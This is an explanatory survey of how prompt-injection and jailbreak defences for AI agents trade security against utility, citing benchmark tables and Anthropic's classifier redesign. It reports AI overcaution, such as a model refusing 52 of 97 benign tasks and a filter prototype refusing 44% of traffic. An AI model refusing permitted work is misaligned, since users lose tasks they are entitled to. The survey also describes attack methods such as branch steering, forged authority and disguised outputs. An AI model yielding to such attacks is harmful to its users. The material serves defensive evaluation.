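Meta-SecAlign adds no computation when the model is in use. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) presents a method that trains the model to reason about whether an instruction fits the user's task. Utility stayed close to that of the undefended model, but the reasoning added tokens, mostly on travel and office tasks that were already long. Neither method guarantees protection, and Meta-SecAlign remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

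Leading commercial models also score well on the fixed attacks. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues measured 80.4% utility and 0.2% attack success for GPT-5, and 92.8% and 2.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody outside the companies can test the same models without their defences, so these figures do not measure how much the defences reduce utility.

Defenses against attacks may have made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuse harmless tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report that the model refused 52 of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark even when there was no attack. That count probably combines several test conditions, because the model completed about 67 of the 97 tasks in the undefended condition. The researchers suspect that Fable 5 associated the test environment with attacks, in which case ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

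### How CaMeL handles an email task

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to limit what an injection can do even if a model follows it. It divides the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing the tools return, and writes a short program for the whole task. The second, quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

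Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in recent messages and send him "Meeting at 3pm". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a very similar example. CaMeL would handle it as follows:

1. The planner writes a program with three steps: read the messages, extract Bob's address, and send the text to that address.
2. The interpreter reads the messages and stores them in a variable that the planner never sees.
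3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. If one message contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the order has no effect on the program, which has no forwarding step.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Before sending, it checks these labels against a security policy.

The last step matters because an attacker could still plant a false address for Bob. The program would then run as written and send the message to the attacker. A policy can prevent this by forbidding messages to any address that came from untrusted content. Nikolaou and colleagues give a nearly identical rule as an example. But such a rule would also block the message when the address is correct.

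Some requests are impossible to plan in this way. If the user writes "Read Bob's email and do what he asks", the planner cannot specify in advance whether to book a room, pay an invoice or edit a file. AgentDojo includes similar tasks, such as following the instructions in a landlord's notice. Even when the request is clear, an agent may need another step partway through. An ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its original plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of the failed tasks.

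The planner must also write code to handle results it has not seen, so developers have to document the format of every tool's output. They need to do this modest job only once for each set of tools.

### How many tasks CaMeL loses

Ma and colleagues compared CaMeL with two less rigid designs. Progent limits the agent's tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request, and can update the policy as the task proceeds. DRIFT also restricts the agent to a planned course, but uses a language model to judge departures from it. Each cell again gives benign utility, then attack success:

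| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 58.6% | 63.2% / 8.2% | 49.1% / 2.6% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 6.9% | 73.7% / 1.8% | 50.9% / 0.3% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 50.4% | 57.9% / 1.5% | 66.7% / 3.9% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% / 22.6% | 78.9% / 2.8% | 59.6% / 1.3% | 38.6% / 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 0.3% | 63.2% / 0.0% | 45.6% / 0.3% | 40.4% / 0.3% |

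CaMeL lowered Claude Haiku's utility by 30 points with no measurable gain against the fixed attack. The losses also depended on the type of task. DeepSeek's completed Slack tasks fell from 20 of 21 to 4 with CaMeL, while its completed travel tasks fell from 16 of 20 to 12.

Stronger models can write better plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under a coordinator, and ran CaMeL on every agent:

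| Model | Benign utility without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding refused tasks | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |

The two strongest models lost 7 and 13 points, while the older two lost 34 and 40. This pattern did not fully hold on a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, where Fable 5 lost 21 points, more than GPT-4.1's 17, and GPT-5.5 lost 5.

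These results probably understate how much the full defense would interfere with legitimate tasks, because Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off the security policies. The losses they measured come only from making the agent plan in advance. A policy that blocked messages to unfamiliar addresses would stop more legitimate tasks.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 4.86 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and completed 30% of tasks, compared with 80% for the undefended agent. In the runs with attacks, CaMeL never used a tool that could change anything, even though many of the users' own tasks required sending a message or making a payment. Their version of CaMeL may therefore have been unusually restrictive.

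### What the guarantee covers

An ordinary agent chooses each action $a_t$ from the user's request $u$ and all the outside content $d_1,\dots,d_{t-1}$ it has read so far. CaMeL's planner writes its program $P$ from the request alone, apart from the fixed descriptions of the tools:

$$a_t=f(u,d_1,\dots,d_{t-1})\qquad\qquad P=g(u)$$

Training can make $f$ less sensitive to hostile content, but a developer can't test every possible $d$. The second formula does not contain $d$, so no wording of an injection can add a step to the program. This property, called control-flow integrity, holds even if both models are easy to fool, provided that the interpreter works correctly and the request itself contains no hostile text.

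The guarantee covers which actions the agent can take, but not whether the information it uses is true. Text in a hotel listing can still cause the quarantined model to recommend that hotel, and a malicious email can distort a summary. Policies limit where such information may go, but someone has to write them correctly. An attacker can also influence which of its planned paths the program takes, a method called branch steering.

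Branch steering is a particular problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. Because the planner cannot see the screen, it has to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and pages that look different from what it expected. Plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches in AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice that the plan told the agent to click. A policy can do little to prevent this, because the coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do.

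The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a message giving Dora feedback on her website, which contained a hidden instruction to send someone else a link. The coordinator copied the website's text into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the attacker's instruction to its plan. Every successful attack on CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. Passing outside text through a separate channel stopped these attacks but lowered GPT-5.5's utility from 73.2% to 66.0%.

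### Lighter restrictions

A much simpler restriction is a tool filter. Before reading any outside content, the model chooses the tools it needs and loses access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, could read them but not send any. In the original AgentDojo tests, the filter cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. It doesn't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of cases.

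Chen, Li and colleagues combined a tool filter with simple markers around outside content. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate fell from 13.3% to 0.4%, while utility fell only from 80% to 77.5%. The agent used 40% fewer tokens, but the average task took 23 seconds instead of 15. On two other models, utility fell by 15 percentage points.

Adding more defences can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. A stack of four (spotlighting, two tools that clean returned text, and a checker of proposed actions) stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 tasks. Chen, Li and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences. In a related test, spotlighting lengthened the title "Help me" enough for a cleaning tool to inspect it. The tool removed "Help" as a suspected command, and the agent wrote "me" in the user's file. Preserving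 information about where the cleaned text came from raised the stack's completion rate from 5% to 35%, less than half the rate without defences.

Restrictions can also act on the computer instead of the agent's plan. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which runs in the core of the operating system and blocks a single suspicious process or network connection while letting the agent continue. Argus reduced utility by an average of 0.7 points across four models, and starting the monitor took about 21 milliseconds. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports larger delays for defences that check the agent's plan. The average AgentDojo task took about 4 seconds undefended, 5.8 with Progent and 11.7 with DRIFT.

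A defense that lowers an agent's utility only slightly on AgentDojo may lower it more on less predictable work. Ma and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life. Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's utility from 46.7% to 6.7% on AgentDyn, but by less than four points on AgentDojo. ROPE, a newer design that allows a sensitive action only if its details can be traced to the user, lowered GPT-4o-mini's utility on AgentDyn only to 43.3%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, ROPE lowered utility by 12 points.

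Defenses often interfere most with tasks in which users delegate the most. The fixed attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini in 43% of cases when the user specified everything, 64% when the agent had to look up details, and 88% when outside content determined the action. Progent and DRIFT prevented most attacks in the last group, but often by allowing the agent only to read, which also kept it from taking the actions the user wanted.

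### Approval prompts and people's time

A developer can keep such features by having the agent ask the user to approve risky actions. In the email example, the agent could show Bob's address and wait for confirmation. Coding agents such as Claude Code already use approval prompts. AgentDojo runs without a person, so its scores don't measure the time and attention these prompts take.

Suppose an agent does 40 tasks a day and asks for approval three times per task. If each decision takes ten seconds, the user spends 20 minutes a day on approvals. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, the user will see a malicious request about every 83 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones, and may well approve it out of habit. Asking only about unfamiliar recipients or large payments would take less time and make each request more noticeable, but some attacks would no longer trigger one.

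People's time is also the main reason that lost tasks matter more than extra computing. Debenedetti and colleagues spent about $4 to run GPT-4o on all 97 tasks, or about four cents each. CaMeL uses 4.86 times as many tokens, which would add about 16 cents per task at that price. If a person needs five minutes to do a failed task by hand, at $30 an hour, each failure costs $2.50. A 50-point loss of utility, as on Gemini 2.5 Flash, would then cost an average of $1.25 per task, about eight times as much as the extra tokens. GPT-5.5's 13-point loss would cost about 33 cents per task, still about twice as much as the extra tokens.

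## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Most of the success rates given so far for attacks on agents come from one fixed attack, which AgentDojo's designers wrote in 2024. A real attacker who fails with one wording can try another. An adaptive attacker either knows how the defence works or keeps revising the attack based on how the defended system responds. Adaptive attacks usually succeed much more often than fixed ones.

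### Why fixed attacks make a defence look cheap and strong

Designers can read a published list of attacks before they build a defence. If they train a filter on that list, it may learn the attacks' stock phrases and miss the same instruction when it is worded differently.

Old attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, either without an added defence or with any of seven defences in place, so the test could not distinguish a good defence from a useless one. An attack that adapted to the undefended model succeeded in 75% of cases.

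Attacks often work best on the model they were developed against. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, recorded 62 successful attacks on three leading models and replayed them. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% of trials on the other two. Attacks collected on older models are therefore a weak test of a new one.

These problems distort the measured trade-off between protection and utility. Utility tests need no attacker, so a stronger attack reduces the measured benefit of a defence but leaves the measured loss of utility unchanged. MELON, for example, reruns an agent without the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lowered utility by about 16 points. It cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 30% to 0%, but that of an adaptive attack only from 100% to 89%.

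Fixed tests can also make a filter's false positive rate look too low. If the attacks are easy to recognise, an engineer can choose a lenient threshold that flags few legitimate inputs. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful adaptive attacks looked like ordinary notes, so a detector could not flag them without many more false positives.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Their paper later appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They used four classes of attacker:

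- programs that follow the model's gradients
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks
- an automated search in which a language model revises earlier attempts
- more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They succeeded every time against circuit breakers and StruQ, and raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 2% to 96%.

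The automated search had up to 800 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro include Google's commercial filter Model Armor and three small classifiers (PromptGuard, Protect AI and PIGuard):

| Defence | Benign utility | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median tries before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
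| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Part of the difference between the two attacks comes from the number of tries. The fixed attack had one try per case, while the search needed only one success in up to 800 tries. That explains how success could rise from 30% to 100% even with no defence. But most successful searches were short, with medians in the table all below 50 tries.

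Attack success rose most strikingly against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, from as little as 1% to above 95%. The 1% was for spotlighting on a Llama model that already had Meta-SecAlign's training, so it reflects both defences. The search succeeded in 99% of cases on that model.

GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The search succeeded in 47% of cases with spotlighting and 69% with sandwiching, compared with 75% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues conclude that these prompts add no robustness, but the spotlighting result does not fit that conclusion well. They expect that a larger search would also break this model, but they did not run one.

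In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison gives people an advantage because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

### Attackers with small budgets

Later tests gave attackers far fewer tries. Ma and colleagues allowed an attacking model six revisions and told it only how often each version succeeded, not which defence it faced. On GPT-4o-mini, attack success still rose from 0% to 28% against PIGuard and from 13% to 33% against DataFilter, which removes suspected instructions from outside text. PIGuard and Protect AI had also cut utility by a quarter to a half on every model.

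Filters failed most often on open-ended tasks, where the user lets outside content determine which action to take. PIGuard let through 54% of adaptive attacks on these tasks, compared with 17% when the user specified everything. An attacker can write an injection for an open-ended task as ordinary data, so a filter that looks for commands may miss it.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, converted three existing tests of agent ability into tests of prompt injection. Their attacker had up to 12 rounds to improve each attack. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave these results:

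| Defence | Benign utility | Adaptive attack success | Tokens relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 25.0% | 1.09 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73.6% | 20.8% | 1.13 |
| PromptArmor (a language model that screens outside text) | 78.0% | 35.4% | 1.19 |
| MELON | 65.1% | 35.4% | 1.67 |
| DRIFT | 70.5% | 22.9% | 1.82 |
| CaMeL | 33.7% | 0.0% | 2.31 |

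Wang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that no defence offers both strong security and strong utility. In their tests, however, spotlighting halved attack success while lowering utility by two points and using 9% more tokens, a far better result than Nasr and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the number of attempts the attackers could make probably matters too. A defence may stop many attackers who can make only a dozen attempts, even if it does little against one who can make hundreds.

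On AppWorld, CaMeL stopped every attack but had less than half the undefended agent's utility. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of open-ended command-line tasks, it completed none. Its security results are also uncertain, because Wang, Xiang and colleagues had difficulty delivering some attacks to it. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because its planner never sees outside content, so their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

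Such designs should withstand new wordings better than filters do, but researchers have tested them less thoroughly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that most of their reported security results still come from fixed benchmarks. An adaptive attacker could, for example, use branch steering instead of trying to add a new command.

### Learning from failed attempts

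Jain and colleagues measured how much attackers gain from having several rounds. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model must, for example, protect a password or judge a research paper by the rules. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests. The attacker saw the defender's earlier answers, while the defender started each round with no memory of the previous one.

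| Defender | Attack success in first round | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Repetition alone does not explain the increase. Across all three defenders, about 0.3% of first attempts succeeded. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one success in about 5% of contests, but attackers succeeded in 11%. A separate experiment on three scenarios gave two attackers 15 attempts each. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 contests, while the other won none.

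Success was still rising in the fifteenth round, so these rates are not upper limits. They may also differ in real products, because the models had no tools and could only produce text.

In tests on three scenarios, attack success fell from 57% to 31% when the defender, like the attacker, remembered earlier rounds. A provider could offer this protection within one conversation at little cost, but an attacker could avoid it by opening a new conversation or account.

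Jain and colleagues also tested adding one paragraph telling the model to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, attack success fell from 41% to 26%. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios involving forged authority but made no difference in protecting a password. It uses few tokens, though it could make a model ignore a genuine correction.

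### Why an exact secret is easier to protect

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secret codes in a model's instructions and had another model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and revised the most successful ones, for up to 500 rounds. The table shows when each defence on its own first suffered a critical leak, which usually meant that all three codes appeared in one answer:

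| Defence | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal the codes | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the conversation | 277 |
| Output filter | none in 500 |

The output filter is a short piece of ordinary software that blocks any answer containing text from the developer's instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attempts against it, although the six runs they describe would add up to 30,000. The defences that relied on the model's judgement all failed, but often only after thousands of attempts, and a test of 25 rounds would have missed every critical leak in the table.

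An exact secret is easy to check for because the developer knows every character. A random code of 20 lower-case letters and digits has more than $10^{31}$ possible values, so a harmless answer will practically never contain it by chance. A filter that looks only for the code can therefore catch every literal copy with almost no false positives, and no argument in the prompt can change how the filter works.

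No such list exists for a category like "help with making a weapon". The same dangerous instructions can take many forms, and a sentence that is harmless in a chemistry lesson may be harmful in another conversation. A filter has to generalise from examples, so it blocks some harmless text and lets some harmful text through.

The perfect score is also partly due to how Deep and colleagues counted leaks. Both the filter and the scoring program looked for exact matches, so a code that the model spelled out or translated into another form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Glukhov and colleagues described this weakness in their proof about reversible codes. Most of Deep's team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The team did not report how many legitimate answers the filter blocked. A filter that covers the whole set of instructions could block an answer that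 only quotes a store's returns policy from them.

Deep and colleagues recommend keeping secrets out of prompts. Separate software can hold a password and use it for the model, so the model cannot leak it. This takes some engineering work, but the product can keep its features.

### How much effort an attack takes

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. This assumption is normal in computer security, but it does not describe a casual attacker. Some of their attacks on filters also used the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see.

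Attack success rates alone are not enough to judge how much this matters, but according to the 2026 survey *SoK*, 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on jailbreaks used no other measure of attacks. The number of tries is a rough measure of the attacker's effort. If each try costs four cents, about the price of running GPT-4o on one AgentDojo task, the median successful search costs 52 cents against undefended Gemini and $1.84 against Gemini with PIGuard. The attacker pays the extra $1.32 once for a working injection. PIGuard also lowers utility by 35 points, which costs the user an average of 88 cents on every task if each failed task costs $2.50. This comparison leaves out the cost of the attacker's own model, the 29% of searches that failed, and the chance that a provider notices repeated attempts.

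Some defences make attacks much harder. In one competition task, adding the defence MELON to Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on cut the share of people's attempts that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. This raised the average number of attempts per success from about 9 to 250. On GPT-5 with little reasoning, however, the success rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) measured attackers' effort in computation. Attacks on JBShield, a detector that reads a model's activations, reportedly had a 0% success rate in some settings, but their adaptive attack succeeded up to 53% of the time. They then built a new detector and attacked it with full knowledge of its design. The best attack succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Other attackers may do better, since Derya and Sunar were testing their own detector.

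An attacker also needs access to the target model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that an automated search succeeded 45% of the time against a small open-weight model but only about 5% against GPT-5. Injections developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so attackers had to develop them on GPT-5 itself, where the provider can limit queries and ban accounts.

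Another objection is that Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone, while companies often combine several. Deep and colleagues found some benefit from combining them. With all their defences except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something but none revealed a secret code, although each of those defences had failed badly on its own. So a combination can resist one automated attacker for 500 rounds, but the test did not measure how many legitimate requests the combination refused.

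### What attacks cost the attacker

A successful jailbreak can make a model less capable. Many jailbreaks disguise the request or require the answer in an unusual form, so the model has to handle the disguise or the form as well as the question. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy Claude Opus 4 lost under two attacks that could get past an earlier version of Anthropic's filters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would give about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

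Jailbreaking reduces accuracy much less in newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of biology questions. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. More capable models were better at decoding the disguised requests, so they were better able to answer them.

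Attackers therefore face a trade-off too, between getting past a filter and keeping the model useful. Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's filter. Some complicated codes did so in 52% to 92% of attempts but removed about a third of the model's ability. The exception to the trade-off was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack on filters, which got past Anthropic's in 92% to 100% of attempts and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning by only 2%.

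Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks will make a model less capable. But they tested harmless questions with short answers, and jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, several jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by an average of 40%.

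## Measurements from deployed systems

Anthropic has published refusal rates and computing costs for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters mainly meant to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Measurements from a deployed service reflect real users' requests, which benchmarks can only approximate. However, the developer chooses what to measure, and outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

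### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what the filter should block and allow. The chemical-weapons list, for instance, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of school chemistry. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write examples for each entry, added translations, paraphrases and known styles of jailbreak, and trained two classifiers on the results. The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier scores the answer token by token as the main model writes it, so users don't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked. In automated tests, the output classifier stopped the answer too late in about 1.2% of attempted jailbreaks.

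In a competition with prizes of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an early prototype, and no single jailbreak they found drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

To make the filter usable, the team added many more examples of harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the new version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase, according to Anthropic's announcement of the system (2025).

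That version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. A low rate for a narrow filter is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a broader one.

The 4.4% comes from fixed attacks, and people who could adapt their attacks did better. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the filter for a week. Of the 339 participants who got the model to answer at least one of eight forbidden questions, four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got all eight in the first five days. The test helped attackers because an automatic grader showed them whether each answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A provider could normally respond to a new attack.

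Sharma and colleagues estimated that the filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's published prices per token rather than processor use. In 1,000 sampled exchanges, the average input had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. The filter's classifiers processed both, so about 97% of the tokens they processed were input that the main model had already processed.

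### How the 2026 redesign works

Attackers had got past the separate input and output classifiers in two ways. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless text, and others had the model answer in disguised language that seemed harmless when read without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Because it checked answers with a larger model than the old output classifier, it needed 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers combined.

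They next put a smaller screening model in front of it. The screening model checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier, an arrangement called a cascade. If screening costs $c_1$ per exchange, the exchange classifier costs $c_2$, and the screening model escalates a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1+e\,c_2$$

A false alarm at the screening stage uses some computation but does not cause a refusal, so engineers can set a low threshold for flagging. A low threshold is useful because attacks that the screening model misses never reach the exchange classifier. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks it receives, the cascade catches only about 90%.

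In this version, the screening model was about a third of the size of the exchange classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. The system used 5.4 times less computation than the original exchange classifier. A newer classifier and better software account for a factor of three in that reduction, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. Screening made up 77% of the remaining computation because the screening model still processed all traffic.

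Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the screening model with a linear probe. After each token, the probe multiplies the main model's activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot\psi_t+b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from every layer at token $t$, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

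$$2\times 46\times 4{,}096\approx 377{,}000\ \text{operations per token}$$

A separate model with 4 billion parameters, which has to process the text from scratch, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token could produce a high probe score, so the system uses a moving average of the probe's scores over recent tokens. When the average crosses a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of production traffic, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the probe and classifier together worked better than either alone, apparently because they tended to make different mistakes.

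Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that probes are hard to fool, because an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic's alignment researchers had warned earlier that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. The recorded exchanges can't settle the question, because nobody designed the attacks in them to fool this probe.

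### Checking the headline figures

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the filter. It counted a high-risk failure when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation relative to last generation | High-risk failures found | Failures per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Production traffic refused |
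|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system uses 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four. Compared with the previous generation, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the filter's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, but it measured the filter's refusals on Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, where the same filter would make up a larger share of the total cost.

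The gain in robustness is much less certain. Testers found one failure in 198,000 queries, compared with about 3.7 expected at the previous generation's failure rate. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for the new system's failure rate runs from less than 1% to about 180% of the old rate.

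Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are valid only if queries are independent, and one attacker may send thousands of variations on the same idea. Anthropic also changed the prizes, half of the questions and the guarded model between tests. The data are therefore consistent with a large improvement, no change or a modest decline.

Participants in a prize competition may fail to find a universal jailbreak even when one exists. Experts working outside the competition found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking has also got past an Anthropic filter in more than 90% of attempts.

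### Why the older design has two refusal rates

Some comparisons list the last-generation design's refusal rate as 0.38% and others as 0.073%, because the two figures come from different classifiers, thresholds and samples. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues found in their 5,000 conversations, using the chemical-weapons constitution. The 0.073% comes from a later version of the same two-classifier design. Anthropic trained that version on a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and recorded its refusals during its first week in production.

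The choice of baseline changes the size of the improvement, and even its direction:

| Baseline | Baseline refusal rate | Change with the final system's 0.050% |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 5,000 conversations | 0.38% | 87% lower |
| Last generation in production | 0.073% | 32% lower |
| Two-stage cascade in production | 0.036% | 39% higher |

Anthropic's announcement uses the 87% figure. The comparison with the last generation in production is more informative because both rates come from large amounts of real traffic. The comparison with the cascade suggests that replacing the screening model with a probe saved a lot of computation and caused somewhat more refusals, though the traffic and the guarded models had also changed.

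The 0.05% refusal rate may overstate the system's false positive rate. The announcement describes it as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system flagged, some of which may have been real attacks. They measured it over a month of "shadow" deployment, in which a system runs alongside the service without affecting what users receive, so the test could not show how often users would rephrase a refused question, complain or leave.

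### Probes at Google and Reflection AI

Google has put probes into its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report the tests behind them, though not refusal rates from the live service. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlapped. The probe they selected and Gemini 2.5 Flash made these errors when each worked alone:

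| Type of prompt | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
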